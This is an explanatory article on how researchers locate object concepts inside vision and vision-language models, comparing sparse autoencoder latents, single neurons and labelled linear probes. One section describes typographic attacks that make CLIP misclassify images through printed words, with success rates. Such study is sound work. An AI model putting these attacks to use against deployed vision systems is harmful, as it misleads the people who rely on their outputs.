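# Finding the internal features that encode object concepts in multimodal vision models, compared with labelled probes

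## Features, concept words and labelled probes

A neural network that processes images turns each one into long lists of numbers, which carry the information that the image shows a cat, a bus or an umbrella. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained networks, including where that information is and what form it takes. Researchers look for it in two main ways. They can search the network for a *feature*, meaning anything inside it that gives one number per input, pick one whose number is high when a certain object is in the image, and attach a word such as "cat" to it. Or they can collect images that people have marked as showing a cat or not, and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to tell the two groups apart using only the network's internal numbers. A word such as "cat" names a *concept*, which is something a person can judge present or absent in an image, most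 often a kind of object.

Training a probe requires labelled images of every object it is meant to detect. Researchers can search for features without labelled images, but they then have to work out what each feature represents, and some features may not represent anything that has a name.

### The models

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which output lists of numbers of the same length, called *embeddings*. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images from the internet and the text that came with them. For each batch of pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) of every image with its own text and lowers it for all the wrong pairings. CLIP can then classify an image into any set of named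 categories by embedding the image and the names and choosing the name with the highest similarity. Working only from class names, it equalled the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, although ResNet-50 had trained on 1.28 million of those photographs.

SigLIP keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the training objective. CLIP's objective scores each true pair against all the other pairings in the batch. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) replaced this with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and text match. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) added captioning and some image-only training tasks.

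DINOv2 has no text encoder, so matching its features to a word such as "cat" requires a source outside the model. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, trained it on 142 million images by having a "student" network match the output of a "teacher" network, whose weights are a running average of the student's past weights. The two networks receive different crops of the same picture, and the student also has to match the teacher's output for some patches hidden from it. Although training used no captions or class labels, the choice of images relied on human categories, because the team selected them for their similarity to collections such as ImageNet.

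LLaVA-NeXT answers questions about images in prose. Its 7-billion-parameter version joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model, Vicuna, through a small two-layer connector (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, *Line of Sight*, 2025). The image encoder has 303.5 million parameters, the connector 21 million and the language model 6.74 billion, according to the LLaVA team's model card (2024). The connector converts each patch of the image into a *token*, a vector of the same kind that the language model uses for a piece of a word. An image is represented by up to four sections and a reduced overview, each with 576 tokens, so it produces at most 2,880 tokens (*Not All Attention Heads Contribute to Critical Visual Token Selection*, 2026). The language model then processes image and text tokens in one sequence.

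### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

At each layer a model computes an *activation vector*, the list of numbers for one image, one patch or one piece of text. In the largest DINOv2 model this vector has 1,536 entries. Where a layer holds one vector per patch, researchers who want one per image often average them, as Rajaram and colleagues did. Small objects then contribute little to the result. An umbrella that covers 20 of 576 patches contributes about 3.5 per cent of the average, unless earlier layers have already copied information about it to other patches.

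The simplest features are *neurons*, the individual coordinates of an activation vector. Some neurons seem to respond to one concept, such as cats or buses, while others respond to unrelated things. In the best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in the informal research essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

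If single neurons are the wrong place to look, the next candidate is a *direction*, a fixed mixture of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, and that an activation vector is roughly a sum of the directions for whatever is in the picture. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write it as

$$x \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} z_k\, d_k ,$$

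where $x$ is the activation vector, $d_k$ is a vector of length one for concept $k$, and $z_k$ is the amount of that concept in the input. They attach three conditions. There are many more directions than coordinates, any two directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few of the amounts differ from zero for any one input.

A little algebra shows why the conditions belong together. To read off the amount of concept $l$, take the dot product of $x$ with its direction:

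$$d_l \cdot x \approx z_l + \sum_{k \neq l} z_k\,(d_k \cdot d_l).$$

The sum on the right is interference from everything else in the picture. It stays small if the directions are nearly perpendicular and few of the $z_k$ are active. A space with 1,536 coordinates has room for only 1,536 exactly perpendicular directions but a great many nearly perpendicular ones, so a model could hold more concepts than it has neurons and still keep them readable.

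None of this guarantees that the directions match human words. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the conditions are at most necessary, so a dictionary of directions can satisfy all of them and still divide the world into categories no person would use. Linearity also has known exceptions. Rajaram and colleagues cite the days of the week, which earlier work found that language models represent non-linearly. For kinds of object, the hypothesis is a reasonable assumption that researchers can test.

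### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is an attempt to find the directions without being told what they are. It is a small network that takes activation vectors from a finished model, rewrites each as a short list of active units, and rebuilds the vector from that list. In formulas close to those of Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*:

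$$z = \phi\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b .$$

The left-hand formula, the encoder, produces $z$, whose entries are the *latents*. There are usually several times as many latents as coordinates in $x$. The right-hand formula, the decoder, adds up one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ for each active latent. Column $k$ is the *decoder direction* of latent $k$ and serves as $d_k$ in the hypothesis.

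The function $\phi$ switches most latents off. In the oldest version it is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the training loss adds a penalty on the total activation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. TopK autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the $k$ largest entries, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the same selection across a whole batch of inputs, so a crowded street scene can use more latents than a photograph of a wall. *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su et al., 2025) compared such methods on CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2 and found that BatchTopK gave slightly better reconstruction than the others for a given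 number of active latents.

The autoencoder's training loss uses no labels, which is the method's attraction but also its weakness, because nothing in the loss rewards a latent for matching a word. Chiaburu and colleagues trained autoencoders in 27 combinations of method, image encoder and dataset, and every one accounted for at least 89 per cent of the variance in the activations. A language model then wrote a description for each of a selection of latents and tried to predict their activations from it. The average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Some of the failure may lie in the captions, because the language model worked from captions of image patches and not from the images. The ReLU versions are also a weaker test of sparse autoencoders, since about half of their latents were active at a time. Still, the results show that good reconstruction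 is not evidence of readable latents.

Some researchers now doubt that extra methods such as SAEs are necessary. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of last-layer neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are easy to interpret after the model is retrained with later improvements to its architecture. From preliminary audits of one language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions fit neurons.

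Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once. But a cat detector must respond only to cats, and a neuron whose output has one meaning can still respond to unrelated inputs. In one of their examples, a neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" when the text concerns the Gospel writer and also when it concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, although the two have only the name in common. Apart from Cammarata's work on image classifiers, these results come from language models, and it is unclear how far they apply to CLIP or DINOv2.

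### Linear probes

A *linear probe* starts from the opposite end. Somebody fixes the concept in advance, collects $n$ images, and gives each a label $y_i$, which is 1 if the object is there and 0 if not. The probe is then logistic regression on the activation vectors:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot x_i + c), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}} .$$

Here $p_i$ is the estimated probability that image $i$ shows the object. Training chooses the weights $w$ and the offset $c$ to minimise

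$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \mu \lVert w \rVert_2^2 ,$$

and the model that produced the vectors stays as it was. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for changing the behaviour of language models, uses essentially this recipe: a sigmoid, cross-entropy against the labels, and a regularisation term to hold the weights down. Where labels are plentiful, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) calls a linear classifier the standard way to find a concept's direction.

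Both a ReLU latent and a linear probe for "cat" respond when a weighted sum of the coordinates exceeds a threshold. (A TopK latent must also be among the k most active latents.) The latent's weights are learned through reconstruction, while the probe's are learned from labels. Given enough labels, the best linear probe on the same vectors can hardly do worse than a single ReLU latent, because the probe could have learned the latent's rule. The interesting quantities are the size of the gap and the number of labels the probe needs to outperform the latent.

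### From feature to word, and from word to feature

After training, a latent has an index but no name. A person or a language model can name it by looking at the images that activate it most and identifying what they have in common. Chiaburu and colleagues obtained the name "branches" from both for latent 2174 of one of their autoencoders. If a model has a language component, its own vocabulary can also supply names. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* describes the logit lens, which compares an image token inside the language model with the model's output vocabulary and can return "taxi" for a patch that covers a taxi. This method works much less well in layers close to the input.

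Someone who starts from the word "cat" instead has to find which of several thousand latents, if any, respond to cats. With labelled images, they can score every latent against the labels and keep the best, as Klotz and colleagues do. Without labels, they can search existing descriptions of the latents, but any mistake in the descriptions carries over into the result. *EasySteer* searches descriptions this way, then uses the decoder direction of the chosen latent as the direction for the concept.

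A search that starts from a feature may find no word for it, because the feature responds to something like orange fur against grass. A search that starts from a word always returns a feature, because some feature always scores highest, but the result for "fox" may be that same fur-and-grass feature rather than one for foxes. A word may also correspond to several features, none of them sufficient alone, which is called *feature splitting*.

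Probes and autoencoders therefore use labels at different stages. A probe needs labels for training, and these also provide its name. An autoencoder trains without labels, but naming a latent requires either labels or a substitute, such as a language model's descriptions. Measuring how well a probe or a latent detects cats also requires labels.

### Ten images, four cats

Suppose there are ten images, four of them with cats. A latent fires on three of the cats and on one fox. *Precision* is the share of its firings that are right, and *recall* is the share of the cats that it catches:

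$$P = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75, \qquad R = \frac{3}{3+1} = 0.75 .$$

The usual single score is *F1*, the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.75 .$$

F1 ignores the five images on which the latent correctly did not fire. That is sensible for objects, because most pictures show no cat, and a latent that never fires would have nearly perfect accuracy despite having zero recall.

Suppose three perpendicular directions in activation space carry the relevant information: $a$ for a cat-like face, $b$ for a fox's muzzle and coat, and $c$ for a curled-up furry body. The latent responds only to $a$.

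| Image | Cat? | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $a - b + c - 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby facing the camera | yes | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Black cat at a window | yes | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Kitten in a box | yes | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Cat asleep, face hidden | yes | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Fox | no | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0 | −1.1 |
| Five others, each | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Raising the threshold on the latent does not help. The fox scores 1.4 and the kitten 1.2, so any threshold that excludes the fox also excludes the kitten, and F1 falls to 0.67 or lower. A *one-latent probe*, a labelled classifier restricted to a single latent, has the same limitation.

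A probe on the whole vector can count the fox direction as evidence against a cat and the sleeping-cat direction as evidence for one. With one such set of weights, shown in the last column, every cat scores above zero and everything else below, which gives an F1 of 1. The fox gets a probability of 0.25 and the sleeping cat 0.73. Training would not stop at these weights, because doubling them and the offset lowers the average cross-entropy from 0.39 to 0.22 without changing any answer. Further doublings keep lowering it, so the loss includes a term that keeps $w$ small.

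The perfect score on its own is very weak evidence that the probe detects cats. In a space of nine or more dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate ten points however they are labelled, and real activation vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A probe could learn to separate these ten images just as well if their labels had been assigned at random. Showing that it detects cats requires testing it on new images.

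Choosing a latent by its score has a similar problem, because a latent can match a small sample by chance. Suppose each latent in a dictionary of 4,096, the size that Papadimitriou and colleagues used, fired on four of the ten images at random. There are 210 ways to choose four images from ten, so about 20 latents would match the cats perfectly by chance. Real latents do not fire at random, but the best of several thousand on a small sample will still look better than it is, so it too needs to be tested on images that were not used to choose it.

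### Correlation, decoding and use

Results of this kind can support three claims, which papers do not always distinguish. The first is that a feature correlates with an object, as the latent above does with an F1 of 0.75. The second is that the object can be decoded from the activations. A probe that works on new images is good evidence of this, but there may still be no single feature that tracks the object, since the probe may combine many directions. The third and most demanding claim is that the model uses the feature, so that changing the feature would change the model's output.

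A latent can correlate with an object label because it responds to something that often appears with the object. For example, a latent that responds to wet streets will score well for umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues therefore argue that a good match with labels does not show that a latent encodes the labelled thing. To address this, they use pairs of images that differ in only one attribute. If the umbrella is removed but the street is still wet, a wet-street latent stays active.

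Probes are open to the same confusion and to another. If two coordinates carry identical information about cats but the later layers of the model use only one of them, a probe may put all its weight on the coordinate that the model ignores, because both predict the labels equally well. Rajaram and colleagues raise this problem for probes in general and turn to *steering*, which means changing the activations along a direction while the model runs and checking whether its output changes as expected.

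## Single neurons: Network Dissection and the neurons of CLIP

If a network has a neuron for cats, that neuron should be active in the part of the image where the cat is. Convolutional networks, the usual design for image models in the 2010s, make this easy to check. Each neuron computes a value at every position of a coarse grid over the image, producing a small map of activations. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first systematic method for naming neurons, which compares these maps with outlines that people have drawn around objects.

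### Matching neurons to outlines

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into one, called Broden. It has labels for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The concepts include scenes, object parts, materials, textures, colours and 584 kinds of object, with an average of 491 images for each kind of object.

For each neuron $k$, the team ran all the images through the network and found the threshold $T_k$ that the neuron's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of positions. They then enlarged the activation map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people marked as concept $c$, the score of the neuron for that concept is the *intersection over union* (IoU):

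$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} .$$

The sums run over all images with labels in the same category as $c$. Each neuron is named after its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

That cutoff is low. Suppose cats cover 10,000 pixels and a neuron marks 1,000 pixels, of which 500 are on cats. Its IoU is 500/10,500, or 0.048, so it counts as a cat detector even though half the pixels it marks are not on cats and it misses 95 per cent of the cat pixels. Its pixel-level F1 is 0.09. The activation threshold is partly responsible for such low scores. A neuron that marks about 0.5 per cent of the total area cannot reach an IoU much above 0.05 for a concept that covers 10 per cent of it, even if every pixel it marks is correct.

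Network Dissection trains no classifier, but it needs many labels to identify which concept a neuron already matches. A probe for cats needs images labelled for cats, whereas Network Dissection needs outlines for every concept it might assign to a neuron, and it cannot assign one that Broden lacks.

To check Network Dissection's names, Bau and colleagues showed people the image regions that most activated each neuron in a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, they accepted 71 per cent of Network Dissection's names, and a second group accepted 91 per cent of the human descriptions. In the first layer, where neurons respond to simple colours and textures, raters accepted only 37 per cent of the method's names.

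The team compared networks by the number of different concepts that had at least one detector. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on places had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen involves finding several objects in it. Versions of AlexNet trained without human labels, for example to restore colour to grey images, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. Tripling the last convolutional layer of AlexNet to 768 neurons produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

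The most informative experiment tested whether neurons are special at all, or whether any direction in activation space would match a concept equally well. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation $Q$ to the activation vectors of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. A linear probe would not notice the rotation, because for any weights $w$

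$$(Qw) \cdot (Qx) = w \cdot x ,$$

so a probe on the rotated vectors can give exactly the same answers as before. High probe accuracy therefore reveals nothing about whether single neurons stand for objects. The team also trained linear classifiers on activations from several networks to recognise human actions. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better, but the best of all, a ResNet trained on ImageNet, had fewer than the same ResNet trained on places.

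### Combining neurons

A neuron can match a concept without being the best way to detect it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, took the same images and thresholds and learned, for each concept, a weight for every neuron in the layer:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\, \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big) .$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation map of neuron $k$, and the bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The result is a labelled probe that predicts an outline. Setting one weight to 1 and the rest to 0 gives the single neuron used in Network Dissection, so the two methods are directly comparable. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best neuron on one set of images and scored it on another, which Bau and colleagues had not done. Fong and Vedaldi also trained a second set of probes to predict only whether the concept appeared anywhere in the image.

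In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the learned combination of neurons matched or beat the best single neuron for 75.7 per cent of concepts when predicting outlines and for 88.1 per cent when classifying whole images. Performance on object outlines peaked at about 16 neurons. Combining neurons improved the outlines two- to fourfold in networks trained with labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them, which suggests that networks trained without labels spread their concepts over more neurons.

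The concepts on which a single neuron outperformed the probe help to show how many labels a probe needs. Fong and Vedaldi found 133 such concepts for whole-image classification in the last layer. Of these, 103 had at most 20 positive training images, and all but one had fewer than 100. With so few examples the probe overfits, whereas choosing one neuron from 256 is much less prone to error. When outlining objects, the probes also failed on those that covered less than 1 per cent of the image.

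Many neurons were the best match for several concepts. Neuron 66 responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it helps to find these animals but cannot tell them apart. A single neuron often stayed below the activation threshold even in images that contained its best concept. Galleries of the images that activate a neuron most strongly do not include such misses, so Fong and Vedaldi argued for showing examples from the whole range of scores.

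### From a labelled direction to the output

Neither method shows whether the network uses the features that the method finds. TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, addresses this with a classifier trained on labelled examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced TCAV and applied it to standard image classifiers and a medical one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a typical use, which is testing whether the concept "woman" mattered when a network classified someone as a doctor.

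The user collects images that show the concept and others that do not, then trains a linear classifier to separate their activation vectors at some layer $\ell$. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the positive examples, is the concept activation vector $v_C$. For an image $x$, TCAV then measures how fast the score of class $k$ rises as the activations move in that direction:

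$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and $h_k$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the score for class $k$. The original TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which this number is positive. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper on adversarial attacks against such tools, describes a version that takes the average instead. A t-test then compares the result with that for random images.

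At the last layer, if the class score is a weighted sum $u_k \cdot f(x)$ plus a constant, its gradient is $u_k$, and $S_{C,k}$ equals $u_k \cdot v_C$ for every image. TCAV then compares the user's linear classifier with the network's own.

TCAV gives better evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses a concept, but errors in the probe's direction carry over to the TCAV result. If $v_C$ is partly a direction for wet streets, TCAV will attribute to umbrellas an effect that is due to rain. The gradient also describes only the effect of a very small change in the activations, whereas steering lets researchers make a larger change and observe the result.

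### Neurons for photographs, drawings and written names

CLIP learned from images paired with text, whereas the networks in these studies learned from images alone or from images with class labels. CLIP's image encoder has more abstract neurons. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described a neuron that responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and an image of the word "spider". They compared it with a neuron in the human brain that responds to photographs and drawings of the actor Halle Berry and to her written name. An ordinary face neuron in InceptionV1 responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings or text.

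The team worked mainly on a mid-sized CLIP model whose image encoder is a ResNet, and studied its last convolutional layer. They looked at the dataset images that most activated each neuron, which is how Goh and Michael Petrov found the Spider-Man neuron. They also used *feature visualization*, which adjusts an artificial image step by step until it strongly activates the neuron, and tested which English words activated it when rendered as images. People then named the neurons. In a sample of 50 neurons, the team judged 76 per cent interpretable (95 per cent confidence interval 64 to 88). Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, each recognisable, and the team could not make sense of the remaining 6 per cent.

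These percentages measure whether a person can find a theme, which is much easier than detecting an object reliably. In the most thorough check, of a neuron for Donald Trump, the team labelled about 650 images by hand without seeing the activations. Over 90 per cent of the images with the highest activations (more than 30 standard deviations above zero) related to Trump. At lower activations, the neuron also responded to associates such as Mike Pence. The check establishes high precision for the strongest activations but not recall, as the team acknowledges in the article's appendix.

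Many concepts had no neuron of their own. Most of the people CLIP can recognise correspond to combinations of neurons. OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons* reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the team never found a San Francisco neuron.

For object classes, the team trained a sparse linear probe on ImageNet that could use only three neurons per class on average. The correct class was among its five best guesses for 56.4 per cent of images. The linear probes in their later experiments got 74.2 per cent right with a single guess, which is a much harder test. Three neurons per class therefore carry considerable information about objects, but much less than an ordinary labelled probe can use. The sparse probe used some neurons for whole groups of classes, such as dogs, birds or string instruments.

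### Fooling CLIP with written words

If a neuron responds both to an object and to its name, writing the name on something else might mislead the model. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a word eight times over images from ImageNet and counting how often the classification changed to the target class. They found some of the words by trying short class names and others by looking for neurons that responded to text. For instance, the neuron for piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and dollar signs.

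| Target class | Text added | Share of pixels changed | Images reclassified as the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The classifiers that failed here were linear probes trained with labels on CLIP's activations. The labels did not prevent the error, probably because few training photographs contained a misleading word, so a neuron that responds to both cats and the word "meow" looked like good evidence of a cat. A detector that works on ordinary photographs can still respond partly to text, and testing it on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal this.

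The attack is only indirect evidence that particular neurons matter, because the added text changes many activations at once. The team tested words describing emotions more directly. They took the neuron that seemed to contribute most to such a word, raised its activation while the model processed a blank image, and found that the image matched the word more strongly. They did not report such a test for objects. More recent work locates part of the mechanism outside the neurons. *Dyslexify*, a 2026 conference paper, traced typographic attacks to certain attention heads, which move information between image positions in CLIP's transformer-based image encoders. Switching these heads off improved performance on images with misleading text by up to 22.06 per cent.

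### Dividing the butterfly neuron

A neuron's effect on CLIP's output depends on the attention heads that come after it. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, used this to divide neurons into smaller parts. CLIP's ResNet ends in a layer whose heads each take a weighted average over the positions in the image and convert it into a contribution to the final embedding. For an image $I$, the embedding is a sum over neurons $n$, heads $h$ and positions $i$:

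$$M(I) = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\Big)\, W^{n,h} .$$

Here $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation at position $i$, $a_i^h$ is the weight the head gives to that position, and $W^{n,h}$ is a fixed vector. CLIP's text embeddings occupy the same space, so each neuron-head pair's contribution can be named after the words with the closest embeddings, without any labelled images.

Bu and Gandelsman replaced each pair's contribution with its projection on a single direction, and accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 70.7 per cent. The formula predicts this, since a pair always contributes a multiple of the same vector $W^{n,h}$. Doing the same to whole neurons, however, lowered accuracy to 66.9 per cent. A neuron's meaning therefore varies somewhat between images, because the heads pass it on in different proportions. Replacing the least influential 80 per cent of pairs with their average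 values lowered accuracy by only about 5 per cent.

Neuron 624 responds most strongly to butterflies, and the words that best describe its direction are "wings", "butterfly" and "kite". Its pairing with head 21 is closer to the word "butterfly" than any other pair in the model. However, this pair contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it, although some of its strongest images have nothing to do with butterflies. The automatic description contained no word for clothing, and the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", so the narrower meaning was visible only from the images. A matching word in CLIP's embedding space can therefore give the right topic without describing what the feature specifically responds to.

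Bu and Gandelsman used the pairs to segment objects in the PASCAL Context dataset, choosing pairs by their similarity to each class name. Their method reached a mean IoU of 26.2 per cent with 20,000 pairs per class, but only 20.0 with 100. The best earlier method they tried on the same network reached 22.8, and a method for CLIP's transformer version reached 40.1. Even when neurons are divided into smaller parts, information about an object remains spread over a great many of them.

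CLIP's transformer version shows similar mixing. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* found that each neuron significantly affects the output for fewer than 2 per cent of images, but one neuron often covers unrelated things, such as ships and cars. The team used these mixtures to generate images that CLIP misclassifies.

### Testing a proposed name

Names chosen from the images that activate a neuron most strongly can be wrong, because those images have several things in common. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) test each name on new images. They first discard neurons whose highest activations do not stand out from their typical ones. For each remaining neuron, they take the 20 images that activate it most strongly, crop them to the active region, group the crops and use CLIP to propose concepts for each group. They then use an image generator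 to make pictures of each concept and measure how often the neuron responds strongly to them (the activation rate). Of the concepts proposed for one neuron in a small ResNet, "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" only 0.26.

Pictures generated from Network Dissection's names for neurons near the output of a ResNet-50 activated those neurons 45 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 58 per cent for CLIP-Dissect, the best earlier method, which uses CLIP instead of human annotations to match neurons with words, and 86 per cent for the new method. Some of that gain may come from leaving out difficult neurons. The test also checks only that a neuron responds to pictures of the concept, not that it stays inactive for everything else. A neuron for dogs in general might well pass as one for curly coats if the generated pictures show curly-haired dogs.

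### The renewed argument for neurons

By 2023 many researchers had given up on neurons as the basic unit of analysis. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding and cited an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts. Cammarata, who worked on the CLIP study, now disputes the interpretation of such cases. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to cats and cars. Goh and colleagues considered a shared shape in 2021 but rejected it because feature visualization produced a complete cat's head with whiskers as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The neuron responds to cars under either interpretation, so the dispute matters little to someone looking for cats.

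Cammarata's broader explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one pattern and comes to respond to related ones during training. The idea comes from the CLIP study, which described a neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Cammarata also trained image classifiers over a 300-fold range of sizes. In smaller networks one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds. If this pattern holds generally, whether a network has a separate neuron for buses depends partly on its size, and failing to find one does not mean that the network mixes buses with unrelated things.

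The essay has drawn criticism. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

In this renewed argument, only Cammarata's work on InceptionV1 and its retrained versions concerns images. The studies by Arora and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and Shone and Dunlap cover only language models, as does a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The reply measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

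One of the language-model studies, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compares neurons directly with classifiers trained on labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for detecting harmful text using the passages that activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and their effects on the model's output. Without any training on labels, these neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than the classifiers.

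## Attaching words to sparse latents in CLIP

Bu and Gandelsman named pairs of neurons and attention heads by comparing their directions with CLIP's text embeddings. The same comparison works for the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's image embeddings. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to dictionaries of 6,144 latents or more and could name roughly 120 latents under their strictest tests.

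### A nested dictionary

A TopK autoencoder uses the same number of latents for every image. A ReLU autoencoder avoids this, but its penalty on total activation also shrinks the latents that should be strongly active. Zaigrajew and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with a *Matryoshka SAE*, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. It ranks the latents once for each embedding $x$, then reconstructs the embedding several times with more and more of them:

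$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}_{k_i}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat{x}_i = W_{\text{dec}}\,z_i + b ,$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \lVert x-\hat{x}_i\rVert_2^2 .$$

In the smallest dictionary, $k_i$ rises from 64 to the full 6,144. Every reconstruction uses the same ranking and decoder, so the top 64 latents also belong to all the larger sets. On their own, these 64 give a rough version of the embedding, and the rest add detail. The team tried equal weights $\alpha_i$ and a "reverse" weighting that favors the smallest sets most. After training, they drop the TopK step and keep every latent with a positive value.

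The autoencoder was trained on the 768-number embeddings that a large CLIP model produced for the roughly three million web images in CC3M. On ImageNet, the reverse-weighted version set 82.9 per cent of latents to zero and left 0.7 per cent of the variance unexplained. The cosine similarity between original and reconstructed embeddings was 0.997, and a classifier trained on the originals gave the same answer for the reconstruction as for the original in 98.7 per cent of cases.

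These figures are less impressive than they look. If 17.1 per cent of 6,144 latents are active, an average image uses about 1,050 of them, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding and too many to read as a description of the picture. Many of the activations are small, and Zaigrajew and colleagues think the small ones help with reconstruction and carry little meaning.

### From a decoder direction to a word

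The naming method comes from Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*. If only latent $k$ is active, the autoencoder's output is a multiple of the decoder direction $d_k$, apart from the bias. A latent for smiles should therefore have a direction close to CLIP's text embedding of "smile". The method embeds every word $v$ in a vocabulary $V$ with the text encoder $T$ and picks the closest:

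$$s_k = \arg\max_{v \in V} \cos\big(d_k, T(v)\big).$$

Attaching words to the latents requires no images. Rao and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words as candidates, while Zaigrajew and colleagues used frequent single words from the captions of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million images with text.

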